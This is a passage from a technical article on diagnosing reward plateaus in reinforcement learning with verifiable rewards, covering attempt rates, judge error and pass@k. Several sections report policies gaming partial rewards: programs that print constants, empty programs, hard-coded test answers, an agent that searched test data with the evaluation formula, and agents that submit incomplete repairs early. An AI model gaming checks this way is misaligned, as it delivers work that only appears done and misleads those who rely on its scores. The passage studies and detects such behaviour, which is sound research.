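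*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers some theory for such jumps. It analyses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), such as test results, on a mixture of shorter and longer tasks. According to its theorem, if the next level of difficulty is far beyond the current one, reward at that level stays near zero for a long time, then rises rapidly until the model has mastered it. During the flat stretch, updates from the shorter tasks continue to improve the policy's internal features, even after the reward for those tasks has stopped rising. The paper cites DELTA's jump as an example of this pattern. But DELTA's setting, a single puzzle family after a switch of reward, fits the theorem only loosely, and although the theorem shows that long flat stretches can end, it can't be used to predict whether a particular one will.

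Sun and colleagues saw the same jump with Nemotron-14B on HAS and with the original model on REGEX, a related pattern-matching family. On a set of programs that simulate bouncing balls, where the model could already solve a few of the basic problems, binary reward alone produced a jump to about 70% around step 200. All these families come from templates, so a single insight can let the model solve hundreds of problems at nearly the same time. In a mixed training set, each problem would need its own insight, and the jumps would probably blend into a gradual rise. Sun and colleagues add that training on a large mixed pool rarely revisits any one hard problem, which further weakens the signal from it.

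### PREPEND: the same early curve without a jump

In a PREPEND puzzle, the program must put a short sequence, such as BR, at the front of the tape. Painters can write only at the end, so one solution is to paint a yellow marker followed by BR, then move each original symbol from the front to the end until the marker is in front. Removing the marker leaves BR followed by the original tape. A program that paints BR at the end without moving anything produces the right tape only if the original was empty or consisted of BR repeated. It could earn a little partial credit that way without getting any closer to the marker solution.

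On this family, Sun and colleagues saw partial reward produce a modest early rise in the partial score but no full solutions.

So the same early pattern preceded near-complete success on the HAS family and complete failure on the PREPEND family, with the same model and the same partial reward. The pattern alone was not enough to decide whether to stop training or continue.

Counting full solutions might have distinguished the two runs, although the curves did not. The 100 warm-up steps contain 76,800 rollouts, so a full-solve rate just under 0.01% on HAS would mean seven or eight full solutions. If PREPEND had the same rate, the chance of seeing none in as many rollouts would have been less than one in a thousand. But if the true rate on HAS was much lower, with only one or two full solutions during the warm-up, the counts would have looked alike too.

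There are also reasons to think the failure on PREPEND is specific to this recipe and this small model. The marker trick proves that the puzzle has a solution, and GPT-5, a much stronger model, had non-trivial success on families of PREPEND's difficulty level without any training on them. Preparing the small model differently might have changed its result.

Preparation mattered on HAS. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues replaced the warm-up with easier puzzle families. The model first learned three basic families, then one of two intermediate families of about equal difficulty, REGEX or COMPR. COMPR asks whether the tape, read as a binary number, reaches some threshold. After REGEX, the model mastered HAS almost completely, but after COMPR it got stuck at a low full-solve rate. If the COMPR run had been the only one, HAS might have looked too hard for this model. Sun and colleagues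 attribute the difference to the fact that REGEX and HAS both involve detecting patterns in a sequence.

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports a similar reversal on a task where the model's rollouts never earned a reward. Several existing training methods had zero success on the test set, but mixing easier samples into the training data was enough to make ordinary outcome rewards work. The obstacle turned out to be the choice of training problems, though the other methods' failures would have suggested that the task itself was difficult.

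### An average reward of 0.6 with no correct answers

The HAS and PREPEND comparison changed the puzzle family, whereas *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi et al., 2026) kept the problem and the reward fixed and changed only the starting point. The task was a single competition problem, to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The equation factors into two lines, which contain 51 and 67 such points. Both lines pass through the origin, so the answer is $51 + 67 - 1 = 117$.

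A correct final answer earned 1. For a wrong answer, a second language model judged which of five milestones the reasoning had reached. These were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, so a wrong answer could earn at most 0.6. Responses lost points for going in circles or leaving out the required answer format. Clay and colleagues gave later milestones more weight because they feared that, with equal weights, the policy might stop after three milestones and settle for a reward that was good enough.

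They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on this problem and measured the success rate of each on 128 rollouts.

| Starting point | Before training | After binary reward | After partial reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the correct answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Fine-tuned to avoid the correct answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For the model in the bottom row, the average reward under partial credit rose steadily to about 0.6, but none of the 128 rollouts was correct. All 128 were attempts at the same problem, so the simple bound applies and puts the true success rate below 2.3%.

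With no full solutions in this stall, the decomposition reduces the average reward to the average for failures. The highest reward a failure can get is 0.6, so nearly every rollout must have been at that ceiling, and most groups would then have zero variance. In the pair-counting problem the ceiling for failures is 0.9, so an average of 0.7 still leaves room for better partial solutions. $m$ is always worth comparing with the highest score a failure can reach.

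Clay and colleagues read the climb as relearning through intermediate milestones, which suggests that the model had relearned every step except the last. But the climb could also come from their reward, which gave a flat 0.6 for the answer 118, the result of counting the origin twice. A policy that always answered 118 would reach the same average without earning the final milestone, which was to notice the double counting. Correcting this mistake in the reasoning would then bring no extra reward unless the final answer was also right. The final answers would distinguish these cases, but a histogram of the rewards can't, because both put a spike at 0.6.

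The suppressed model fits the definition of a partial-credit plateau, since the same network reached 92.2% under the same reward from a different starting point. But partial credit didn't cause the plateau, because the suppressed model also stayed at 0% with binary reward. For the unmodified model, partial credit worked far better than binary reward. A team that saw only the suppressed model's curve might well blame the reward and replace it, which would not have helped.

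The experiment is artificial, since few teams train a model to avoid the right answer before asking for it. It also used only one algebra problem with hand-made milestones, so it provides little evidence about how often such stalls occur in practice. It does show that the average reward can climb to the highest value a failed attempt can receive without the model ever producing a correct answer.

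A simpler task in the same paper shows a milder version of the problem. The policy had to reproduce a film quotation exactly, and the partial score was higher when its output needed fewer single-character edits to match. Qwen3-1.7B produced the quotation about 0.5% of the time before training. Training with the partial score raised that to 48.8%, compared with 10.0% under binary reward. But when fine-tuning had already made the quotation common, the partial score led to fewer exact matches than binary reward. Clay and colleagues suspect that it rewarded near misses too much.

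### When a language model awards the partial score

Tests at least check something the finished program has to do. For long tasks, developers often use a rubric instead, a list of weighted criteria that a language model applies to the rollout. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how well rubric scores agree with the final result for coding agents, which repair software through long sequences of commands. Their criteria included signs of good work, such as finding the relevant code or checking an edit for side effects. The language model applying them was given only the first 40 turns of each rollout.

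Yao and colleagues took pairs of rollouts with different final rewards and checked whether the rubric scores put them in the same order. They did for 60.9% of 21,938 pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and the average ranged from 53.9% to 70.1% during training. This comparison slightly understates the rubric's agreement with the final reward, because ties in the rubric score counted as errors. The final reward in these training runs was the share of tests passed, so the figure probably measures agreement with another partial score, and agreement about full solutions could be higher or lower.

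Some of the disagreement may be harmless. A rollout can start well and fail after turn 40, or do useful work that no test covers. Yao and colleagues used older rollouts to write and tune the rubrics, and agreement was higher, at 72.9%, on held-out pairs from those rollouts. They caution against directly comparing the two figures, but note that the policy drifts away from the older rollouts as it trains. A rubric can therefore become less reliable while its score is rising.

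The rubrics were still useful for training despite their low agreement. Agents trained on them resolved 51.6% of the test tasks, compared with 49.7% for agents trained on the final reward and 44.5% before training. The gap between the two trained groups is small, and the published error margins leave out variation between training runs. A noisy score can still improve a model because each update averages over many groups, so random errors largely cancel, but errors that always favour the same behaviour remain however large the batch. Likewise, averaging thousands of rollouts per step smooths the plotted curve but doesn't correct for a judge that consistently overrates tidy-looking work.

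### How far the pattern narrows the diagnosis

If the partial score is rising, the updates are reaching the policy, the checker gives different scores to different outputs, and at least some groups have varied rewards. But a single broken test could still keep the full-solve rate flat, and so could a token limit that cuts off only the longer, complete solutions.

A rising partial score with almost no full solutions hardly helps to distinguish between a plateau, genuine difficulty and a late jump, because all three would be expected to produce it. Someone who thought before looking at the log that genuine difficulty was twice as likely as a late jump should still think so afterwards. A longer flat stretch makes a jump in the near future less likely, but the HAS run was flat for 450 steps, and there is no established limit after which a jump becomes implausible.

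A growing number of full solutions, spread over several problems, is evidence for an unfinished run over the other explanations, even if the full-solve rate is far below 1%. If failed attempts already earn the highest score a failure can get, the model has nothing more to learn from partial credit, and further training on that reward is unlikely to help unless full solutions also appear. Waiting is easier to justify if the best failures are still improving, although PREPEND's partial score also improved for a while.

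A partial score also doesn't show whether the policy attempted the full solution. In the pair-counting problem, a rollout that scores 0.7 may be a failed attempt at the full solution, using a lookup table with a bug, or it may just compare every pair. The two rollouts look identical in both curves and in the histogram, so telling them apart requires reading the programs.

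## Counting attempts at the full solution

Reading the programs gives us a number that the curves leave out, the attempt rate. It is the share of rollouts that try to solve the whole problem, whether or not they succeed. In the pair-counting problem, a buggy lookup-table program counts as an attempt and the every-pair program does not. Success per attempt is the share of attempts that are full solutions. If only attempts can be full solutions, then

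$$\text{full-solve rate} = \text{attempt rate} \times \text{success per attempt}.$$

The full-solve rate can therefore stay flat while two underlying changes cancel each other out. The table gives invented numbers for 1,000 rollouts each from an early checkpoint and two possible later ones.

| Checkpoint | Attempts | Full solutions | Attempt rate | Success per attempt | Full-solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
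| Early | 400 | 20 | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| Late, run A | 100 | 20 | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Late, run B | 450 | 20 | 45% | 4.4% | 2% |

The policy in run A has mostly stopped attempting the full solution, while the policy in run B attempts it about as often as before and still fails. Chance could easily explain the difference between 5% and 4.4%, but not the rise to 20%, which has a 95% interval of about 13% to 29%.

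Run A's counts suggest a partial-credit plateau. Its attempts succeed four times as often as before, but the policy makes only a quarter as many. At its old attempt rate and new success rate, it would solve the problem in 8% of rollouts. Run B's counts suggest that the problem is hard for the policy, because hundreds of attempts at each checkpoint show no improvement. But the success rate could still jump later in training, and a broken test that rejects most correct programs would produce the same counts. It's worth reading a few of run B's failed attempts before concluding that the policy can't write a correct program.

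### When an attempt pays

The reward alone can explain a falling attempt rate. Let $q$ be the success per attempt, $m_a$ the average score of a failed attempt, and $s$ the score of the safe partial solution. An attempt earns $q + (1-q)\,m_a$ on average, which is more than $s$ only if

$$q > \frac{s - m_a}{1 - m_a}.$$

Suppose the every-pair program scores 0.7 and failed lookup-table programs average 0.3. Attempts have to succeed 57% of the time to match the every-pair program. At a success rate of 5% they earn 0.335 on average, and at 20% they earn 0.44. Both averages are below 0.7, so partial reward makes attempts less frequent on average, even though it reinforces each successful one. This is how the two rates in run A can move in opposite directions. If failed attempts also score 0.7, the threshold is zero and attempts don't lower the average reward. Binary reward has no such threshold,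 since any success gives attempts a higher average reward than the every-pair program.

Partial reward would reduce attempts at the full solution whether they succeed 20% of the time or never, so a falling attempt rate by itself is weak evidence for a plateau. The evidence is much stronger if the policy stopped making attempts that sometimes succeeded. The log should record the average score of failed attempts separately from that of non-attempts, because the threshold depends on both.

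### Easy problems can produce the same numbers

A policy that has learned nothing about full solutions can also produce run A's row. Suppose a quarter of the problems are easy, with a success per attempt of 20%, and the rest are impossible for this policy. Early on, it attempts every problem in 40% of rollouts, so the overall success per attempt is 5%. Later it stops attempting the impossible problems but attempts the easy ones as often and as successfully as before. The overall attempt rate falls to 10% and the success per attempt rises to 20%, as in run A, even though the only attempts the policy gave up were certain to fail.

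The comparison therefore has to be made within problems, with the same problems and the same number of rollouts at both checkpoints. Here the easy problems would have a 20% success rate at both. The impossible problems have no attempts at the late checkpoint, so their success rate there is undefined. At the early checkpoint, all 300 attempts at them failed, so if those problems are similar to each other, their success rate was probably already below 1%.

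Training groups are too small to estimate how often the model attempts the full solution. At an attempt rate of 10%, a group of 16 rollouts contains one or two attempts. Drawing 200 rollouts per problem from each frozen checkpoint would give about 20 attempts from the later checkpoint, which is still only enough for a rough estimate on any single problem.

Selection can also happen within a problem. A policy may start on the lookup table in its reasoning, get stuck, and submit the every-pair program instead. Counting only submitted programs leaves just the attempts that went well, which raises success per attempt without any gain in skill. It is safer to count abandoned attempts separately.

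### Rules for code

The definition of an attempt should not depend on the score, and a team should write it down before looking at the later checkpoints. Anyone labelling by hand should see neither the score nor the checkpoint. For code, a program can apply many of the rules:

- Run the submission on two inputs with different correct answers. If it prints the same text both times, treat the output as hard-coded and don't count an attempt unless the code shows a real method with a bug.
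- Search the source for the sample inputs in the prompt. A program that passes the visible tests and none of the hidden ones may simply contain the visible answers.
- Check for missing branches. An attempt has code for every case the problem requires, even if some of that code is wrong. An empty branch with a comment about finishing it later does not count.
- Time the program on lists of 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 numbers. Each doubling roughly quadruples the running time of an every-pair program but only about doubles that of a lookup-table program. This works even when the output is wrong.

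Sometimes a response that doesn't attempt the full solution will still pass every test. The product formula leaves out these successes, so they need a separate count, and the tests probably need to be improved.

Labels are least reliable early in training, when many programs are too broken to read. *Agnostics*, the paper on training models in less common programming languages, used a language model to classify bugs in OCaml programs written before and after training with binary reward. The share with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%, and the share that misused built-in functions fell from 60% to 32%. Logic flaws rose from 18% to 25%, which the paper attributes to shallow bugs no longer hiding deeper ones. An attempt rate could likewise rise just because more of the programs are readable. One remedy is to keep an "unclear" category and calculate the attempt rate twice, counting all the unclear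 programs as attempts and then none.

### Programs that print "0"

In the Lua experiment in *Agnostics*, many of the inspected programs just printed a constant. This is the clearest published case of partial credit rewarding programs that don't attempt the problem. Such a program could get the 0.2 credit for a wrong answer almost every time, while a real attempt risked getting nothing if it crashed or timed out. If a share $q$ of attempts succeed and a share $c$ crash or time out, the average attempt earns $q + 0.2(1-q-c)$, which exceeds 0.2 only when $q > c/4$. For example, if 60% of attempts crash or time out, more than 15% must succeed for attempts to earn more on average than printing a constant.

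The paper gives these scores for the finished models, in percent of sampled programs that passed all tests:

| Training reward | LiveCodeBench problems | Held-out Codeforces problems |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 23.00 | 24.76 |
| With 0.2 credit, first run | 18.57 | 13.33 |
| With 0.2 credit, second run | 20.16 | 15.62 |

The LiveCodeBench gap is less certain than it appears. Two further runs with binary reward and the same group size and temperature scored 19.87 and 21.58, so the second partial-credit run is within the ordinary variation between runs. Both partial-credit models also scored well above the untrained model's 11. The gap on the Codeforces problems is larger, at 9 to 11 points, but it is based on 105 problems and one binary-reward run.

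These results are consistent with a policy that replaced attempts with constants, but they don't show that this happened. *Agnostics* does not report how many programs ignored the problem, or how that number changed. Constants could account for the lower scores if they replaced attempts that sometimes succeeded, but they had little effect on scores if they mostly replaced programs that would have crashed.

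Other kinds of partial credit in the paper gave similar results. When programs earned a reward for running without errors, or for passing only the public tests, the models were very likely to exploit it, for instance by writing empty programs or hard-coding test answers.

A policy can exploit credit for format in the same way. In an arithmetic game that gives a reward of 0.1 for any answer inside the right tags, the policy can get that reward by writing tagged answers over and over. The average reward then rises without any improvement in arithmetic. These rollouts are hard to label because one may give a correct answer first and then repeat itself until the token limit cuts it off in the middle of a tag. A checker that reads only the last tag could give that rollout zero. Labelling the first complete answer avoids counting the rollout as a failure to try.

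### The last stage reached

A task with many steps rarely has one program to inspect, but it usually has stages. Yao and colleagues point out that under a binary reward, a coding agent that reproduced the bug and found the responsible module gets the same zero as one that browsed unrelated files. Recording the last stage each rollout reached distinguishes these two cases. A rollout then counts as an attempt if it reached the stage where the full solution is built, such as editing the faulty module and testing the edit.

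The log should also record why each rollout ended. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an evaluation of agents on research tasks, describes a rollout that stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds. The agent wrote a hypothesis, said it was ready for the next instruction, and ended its turn without writing any experiment code. It received a reward of 0. This rollout should be labeled "stopped by choice after the idea stage" to distinguish it from one whose experiment ran and failed.

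In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026) gave partial credit for such stages. Their agent, a 3-billion-parameter model, wrote programs for machine-learning competitions. A frozen copy of the same model inserted up to seven print statements into each program to mark steps such as loading the data, defining the model and predicting the test labels. Each expected line in the output earned 0.1. Because this copy was not trained, the agent had less opportunity to learn to fake the print statements.

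This reward's scale makes stopping early unattractive. A program that failed completely earned −10, and credit for all seven stages raised that only to −9.3. A valid submission earned its competition score, generally between −1 and 1. Even if a failed attempt lost all its stage credit, attempting the full solution would earn more on average than stopping at −9.3 once more than 7% of attempts produced a valid submission with a score of 0. With the 0.2 credit in *Agnostics*, more than 20% of attempts would have to succeed in the same worst case.

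Yang and colleagues left the stage credit out of the average competition score they plotted, so it could not inflate the curve. In the three tasks they show, the score rose and levelled off faster in runs trained with stage credit than in runs without it. The best solutions with stage credit were 22% better on average. On one image task, a run without stage credit never produced a valid submission. Partial credit evidently helped, but the paper does not show how many rollouts reached each stage as training went on.

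Two of their other runs settled on a shortcut for different reasons. On a text-classification task, the policy converged on a logistic regression that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, while a slower random forest scored 0.65. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the training system, which collected more samples of fast programs than of slow ones. On another task, which asked for the phrase that carries a tweet's sentiment, the agent skipped machine learning. It hard-coded the evaluation formula and used it to search the test data for phrases. Because that program runs to the end, the "last stage reached" measure would make it look complete even though it never trained a model, which a record of every stage would show.

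### Agents that finish early

An agent that declares itself finished too soon may also be making fewer attempts at the full solution. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, trained agents to fix C and C++ code that did not compile. A repair earned 0.5 if the code compiled and 1 if a judge model also found it equivalent to a reference repair. Starting from the same checkpoint, they compared this reward alone with two additions. One used scores for individual steps to decide which steps each update should affect most. The other rewarded the policy for matching, token by token, a version of the model given a hint about the repair.

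| Training signal | Rollouts that call "finish" | Average steps | Repairs that compile | Correct repairs | Correct share of compiling repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 79% | 23.5 | 86% | 48% | 56% |
| With step scores | 84% | 17.0 | 90% | 53% | 59% |
| With imitation of the hinted model | about 98% | about 12 | about 75% | about 35% | about 47% |

(The first column comes from training rollouts, the others from 400 test tasks. The last column is the correct repairs divided by the compiling ones.)

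Both additions led to shorter rollouts and more calls to "finish", but one improved the repairs and the other made them worse. Finishing early is therefore a sign of giving up only if success also falls. In the bottom row, fewer repairs compiled, and fewer of those that compiled were correct. Li, Su and colleagues conclude that this policy kept most of its editing skill but submitted incomplete repairs, perhaps because the hinted model's text contained a lot of language about summarising and submitting. Partial credit was not the cause, because the run in the top row had the same 0.5 credit and did not develop this problem.

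Removing the 0.5 credit didn't help either. Training with a binary reward from the same checkpoint ended with 47.5% correct repairs, and fewer rollouts finished normally. Under the graded reward, about 30% of rollouts stayed at 0.5, which would appear as a spike in a histogram. That spike may include both failed attempts at the full solution and shortcuts, such as deleting the code that caused the error, which don't count as attempts.

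*Learning When to Continue and When to Stop* (2026) also treats stopping as a separate problem. It identifies two failures in a related imitation method, premature termination and repetitive over-generation, and adds a training signal for each. The signal for premature termination trains the policy to agree with a fixed teacher about whether the reasoning should continue.

None of these papers reports an attempt rate over the course of training, and published examples are hard to find. *Agnostics* reports the two parts of the reward and some inspected programs, Yang and colleagues report scores and running times, and Li, Su and colleagues report exit reasons and step counts. We don't yet know whether the attempt rate usually falls during a partial-credit plateau, so a team can't compare its own rate with a known pattern.

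### When a judge model does the labelling

Rules can't settle every case. For example, it takes judgement to tell whether a repair addresses the error or only hides it. A language model can make that judgement for thousands of rollouts, but its mistakes matter most when attempts are rare.

Li, Su and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts with human labels on 400 repairs that compiled. Two annotators labelled each repair without seeing the judge's verdict or which checkpoint the repair came from, and a third resolved disagreements. The judge's verdict matched the final human label for 90% of the repairs. The judge accepted 24 of the 208 repairs that people rejected (11.5%) and rejected 16 of the 192 that people accepted (8.3%).

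That judge assessed correctness, but suppose a judge of attempts had the same error rates. If the true attempt rate is $a$, the judge reports

$$a_{\text{obs}} = 0.917\,a + 0.115\,(1-a).$$

A true attempt rate of 40% would be measured as 44%, but a true rate of 10% would be measured as 19.5%, with more than half of the counted attempts false. If there were no attempts at all, the measured rate would still be 11.5%. In run A, success per attempt at the late checkpoint would appear to be about 9% instead of 20%, so judge error would hide much of the change.

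Solving the equation for $a$ corrects the bias. Li, Su and colleagues applied this method, called the Rogan–Gladen correction, to their results. It lowered the two success rates from 48% and 53% to 45.5% and 51.7%, slightly widening the gap between them. For small rates, the correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the judge's errors. With 208 hand-labelled negatives, the 95% interval for the 11.5% false-positive rate runs from about 8% to 17%. An observed attempt rate of 19.5% could then mean a true rate of about 4% to 14%.

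The choice of hand-labelled examples also affects the measured error rates. Li, Su and colleagues took half of their sample from repairs the judge had accepted and half from those it had rejected. Error rates from such a sample need reweighting to match the judge's actual mix of verdicts. Their judge accepted a little over half of the compiling repairs, so the adjustment would be small, but it would be large for a judge that labels one rollout in five an attempt. A random sample from each checkpoint avoids the need to reweight. To show that a judge mistakes fewer than 1% of non-attempts for attempts, a team would need about 300 hand-labelled non-attempts, all of which the judge labels correctly.

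## Falling pass@k and shrinking variety among rollouts

Labelling attempts requires written rules or a judge model, while pass@k and the variety among rollouts for the same problem come straight from the checker's results. Both should fall if a policy is settling on one kind of partial solution. But both can also fall in a successful run, and pass@k can't fall on problems the policy never solved.

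### How pass@1 can rise while pass@16 falls

Suppose a policy solves one problem with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.02. After training, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.002. These are the averages over the two problems:

| $k$ | pass@k before training | pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 64 | 0.86 | 0.56 |

pass@1 is just the average success probability, so the large gain on the first problem outweighs the small loss on the second. At $k=16$ the gain no longer counts, because sixteen tries at a problem with a 50% success rate almost never all fail. The loss counts a great deal, since the chance of solving the second problem at least once drops from 28% to 3%.

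A problem's pass@k rises whenever its success probability rises, so a real fall in average pass@k means the policy has become worse at one or more problems, even if pass@1 looks good. But small falls are often noise. With only 16 rollouts per problem, the pass@16 estimate for each problem is either 0 or 1, and a problem with a steady solve rate of 4% counts as solved about half the time.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training runs on one or a few GPUs, reports a case in which pass@1 rose by about two points while pass@64 fell by about three. Verma treats pass@1 as a measure of reliability and pass@k as a measure of what the model can solve at all. On that reading, training made the model more reliable at what it could already do but added no new abilities.

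### Partial reward against binary reward

If partial credit makes policies settle, models trained with it should end up with a lower pass@k than models trained with binary reward. Li and colleagues tested this on code. They trained three models with GRPO and one of the three with RLOO as well. They ran each combination of model and algorithm for 768 steps under each reward, with all other settings fixed. They then drew 16 rollouts for each of 403 held-out problems. The table gives the score under partial reward minus the score under binary reward, in percentage points.

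| Model and algorithm | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@8 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | +0.3 | −0.6 | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | −2.2 | −1.5 | −1.7 | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | −0.1 | −0.3 | −1.0 | −1.7 |

In three of the four rows, partial reward barely changes pass@1 but lowers pass@$k$ by more as $k$ grows, as we'd expect if it made the policy lose some of its rare solutions. In the fourth, Qwen3-4B does worse under partial reward by roughly the same amount at every $k$, which looks more like a generally weaker model than a loss of variety.

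The differences are small and call for some caution. In the first row's comparison, 15 test problems were solved only by the binary-reward model and 8 only by the partial-reward model. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 21% of the time. All four pass@16 differences are in the same direction, but they come from the same training and test problems, so they are not four independent results. The comparison also covers only finished models, so it doesn't show whether pass@16 fell during any run or, as may be the case, rose less under partial reward.

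The first model's results under the two rewards agreed on 97% of the training problems, and the 97 exceptions mentioned earlier split almost evenly, 52 to 45. If partial credit often kept this model from solving problems it could otherwise solve, the split should have been lopsided. But this test is coarse, because a problem whose success rate is ten times lower under one reward can still count as solved under both.

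Li and colleagues also trained the first model with partial reward for 256 steps and binary reward for the other 512. Its pass@16 was 57.8%, compared with 57.6% for binary reward throughout and 55.6% for partial reward throughout. So the switch removed partial reward's deficit, if it was real. Giving harder tests more weight did not remove it (55.3%).

*Beyond Binary* includes a similar comparison for Qwen3-8B, which could revise each program over up to four turns. The paper reports only pass@1, so it has no evidence about variety. Training on the raw share of tests passed gave these results:

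| Benchmark | Binary reward | Share of tests passed | Share of tests passed, plus a reward for full solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-Plus | 91.2 | 91.7 | 92.1 |
| BigCodeBench, full | 60.9 | 59.5 | 61.2 |
| BigCodeBench, hard subset | 43.3 | 43.5 | 44.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 30.5 | 29.6 | 32.0 |
| Codeforces problems | 31.6 | 29.4 | 35.8 |

The paper's text describes partial reward on its own as worse than binary reward, especially on harder benchmarks, but the numbers are more mixed, with three losses and two slight gains. Part of the large improvement in the last column comes from other changes to the training method. With those changes and no partial credit, the model already scored 34.7 on the Codeforces problems.

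Together, the two papers suggest that partial credit usually makes little difference to pass@1 on ordinary coding problems and may lower pass@16 by a couple of points. An effect that small would be very hard to notice in a single run's log.

### Binary reward can narrow a policy too

Pass@k can fall for reasons other than partial credit, which makes a fall weaker evidence of a partial-credit plateau. As an invented example, suppose a policy has two methods and chooses between them without regard to the problem. Method A solves two of three problems, and method B solves the third. If the policy uses method A 90% of the time, the average pass@1 is $(0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1)/3 = 0.63$ and the average pass@16 is 0.94.

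Under binary reward, method A earns a reward on two problems out of three and method B on only one, so training makes method A more likely. By the time the policy uses method A 99.9% of the time, pass@1 has risen to 0.67 and pass@16 has fallen to 0.67. The policy now almost never solves the third problem, although no rollout ever earned partial credit. It could have learned which method each problem needs and solved all three, but always using method A is an easier way to raise the average reward.

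When pass@k falls, the next step is to check what replaced the full solutions on problems whose solve rate dropped. If the policy used to solve the pair-counting problem in 4% of rollouts and now writes the every-pair program every time, for a score of 0.7, partial credit is a plausible cause. If the failures now score 0.1 and the policy is using a method that works on other problems, partial credit probably isn't the cause. A binary-reward run from the same checkpoint provides a baseline, because partial credit can't have caused the part of the fall that both runs share.

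### When pass@k starts at zero

Before training, a model often finds no full solutions to the problems that partial credit is meant to help with. In the HAS experiment, the model solved none of the puzzles at pass@128 before training, so its pass@128 could not fall. A level pass@k on such problems is therefore not evidence that the policy still produces varied rollouts.

The checker still records which tests each rollout passed, so some substitutes are possible. The case for them rests on reasoning, except where a source is named. The table shows three invented groups of 16 rollouts for the pair-counting problem. The "fast" programs use a lookup table but contain a bug. The early version passes all three long-list tests and three of the seven short-list tests, and the later version fails only one short-list test.

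| Checkpoint | Rollouts | Average score | Best score | Distinct sets of tests passed | Tests passed by at least one rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 8 every-pair, 2 fast, 6 broken | 0.43 | 0.7 | 3 | 10 of 10 |
| Late, settled | 16 every-pair | 0.70 | 0.7 | 1 | 7 of 10 |
| Late, improving | 12 every-pair, 4 fast | 0.75 | 0.9 | 2 | 10 of 10 |

The two late checkpoints have similar averages and no full solutions, but they differ clearly in the other columns. The values in those columns all tend to grow with the number of rollouts, so a fair comparison needs the same number from each checkpoint.

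**The best partial score among $k$ rollouts** is the most direct replacement for pass@k. Taking the highest score in one group is noisy, but the usual estimator for pass@k extends to graded scores. Sort the $n$ scores from lowest to highest, $s_{(1)} \le \dots \le s_{(n)}$, and compute

$$\text{best@}k = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\, s_{(i)} .$$

The fraction is the probability that the $i$-th lowest score is the best of $k$ scores drawn without replacement. If every score is 0 or 1, the formula gives pass@k. With one rollout at 0.9 and fifteen at 0.7, best@8 is 0.8.

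The first of two problems with this measure is that most tests may be easy. *Beyond Binary* measured test difficulty on TACO, a collection of competitive-programming problems. For 53% of the problems, Qwen3-8B already passed more than 90% of the tests in over 80% of its programs before training. The best score on such a problem starts close to 1, so it has little room to rise. It helps to list the hard tests at the first checkpoint and compute the measure on those alone.

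The other problem is that the best score may belong to a program with the wrong approach. Li and colleagues examined 392 groups without a full solution, taken from an early checkpoint. A judge model compared each failed program with a correct one and classified it as either a fixable version of the same approach or something fundamentally different, such as a method that is too slow. Of the 318 groups with programs of both kinds, 116 (36%) had a fundamentally different program that outscored every fixable one. Other prompts and a second judge model gave figures between 29% and 37%. So although a rising best score is decent evidence of progress on average, it is poor evidence of progress on any one problem.

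**The number of distinct sets of tests passed** shows whether the rollouts fail in different ways. In the settled group, all 16 rollouts fail the same three tests. A lower number isn't always bad, because it also falls when a policy stops writing broken code. We can correct for this by ignoring any set that is contained in another. The early group then has two sets, one for the every-pair program and one for the fast program, since each passes tests that the other fails. The settled group has one set and the improving group has two. Tests that time out at random inflate the count, so it's worth running the same program twice to see whether its set changes.

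**The number of tests that at least one rollout passes** may be the most useful of the three measures for spotting a plateau. When the fast program disappears from the group, this number falls from ten to seven, even though the average score rises. For a policy that has never solved the problem, this drop is the nearest equivalent to a dip in the full-solve rate. It happens for the same reason, since partial reward favours the every-pair program (0.7) over the fast program (0.6).

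Coverage can also point to a fault in the setup. If 128 rollouts from one checkpoint all fail the same test, the bound used for full solutions puts the policy's pass rate on that test below 2.3%. Someone should run a known correct program on the test before concluding that it is too hard.

Rollouts can reach full coverage without being close to a full solution. In the HAS puzzles, where a program must accept some robots and reject others, one program that accepts every robot and another that rejects every robot together pass all the tests, but neither has solved anything. For yes-or-no problems, a fairer count would pair each "yes" test with a "no" test and give credit only if the same program passes both. Even then, two programs may each handle half of a problem with methods that can't be combined.

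### Groups in which every rollout earns the same

Under binary reward, a group of $n$ rollouts has zero variance if they all succeed or all fail, and the probability of this is

$$p^n + (1-p)^n .$$

In the two-problem example, with 16 rollouts per group, the average of this probability rises from 36% before training to 58% after it. Pass@1 also rises, from 0.26 to 0.45, even though the increase in the average looks alarming. About 9 of the 58 points come from the first problem, which the policy now sometimes solves in all 16 rollouts. About 48 come from the second problem, where all 16 rollouts now fail in nearly every group.

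Verma recommends logging the numbers of all-right and all-wrong groups separately, because all-right groups suggest using harder problems and all-wrong groups suggest using easier ones. Partial reward adds a third kind of group, in which every rollout earns the same score between 0 and 1. A partial-credit plateau produces many of these groups, so they need their own count. A single count of zero-variance groups would mix them with problems the policy has mastered, and a binary-reward log would count them as all wrong.

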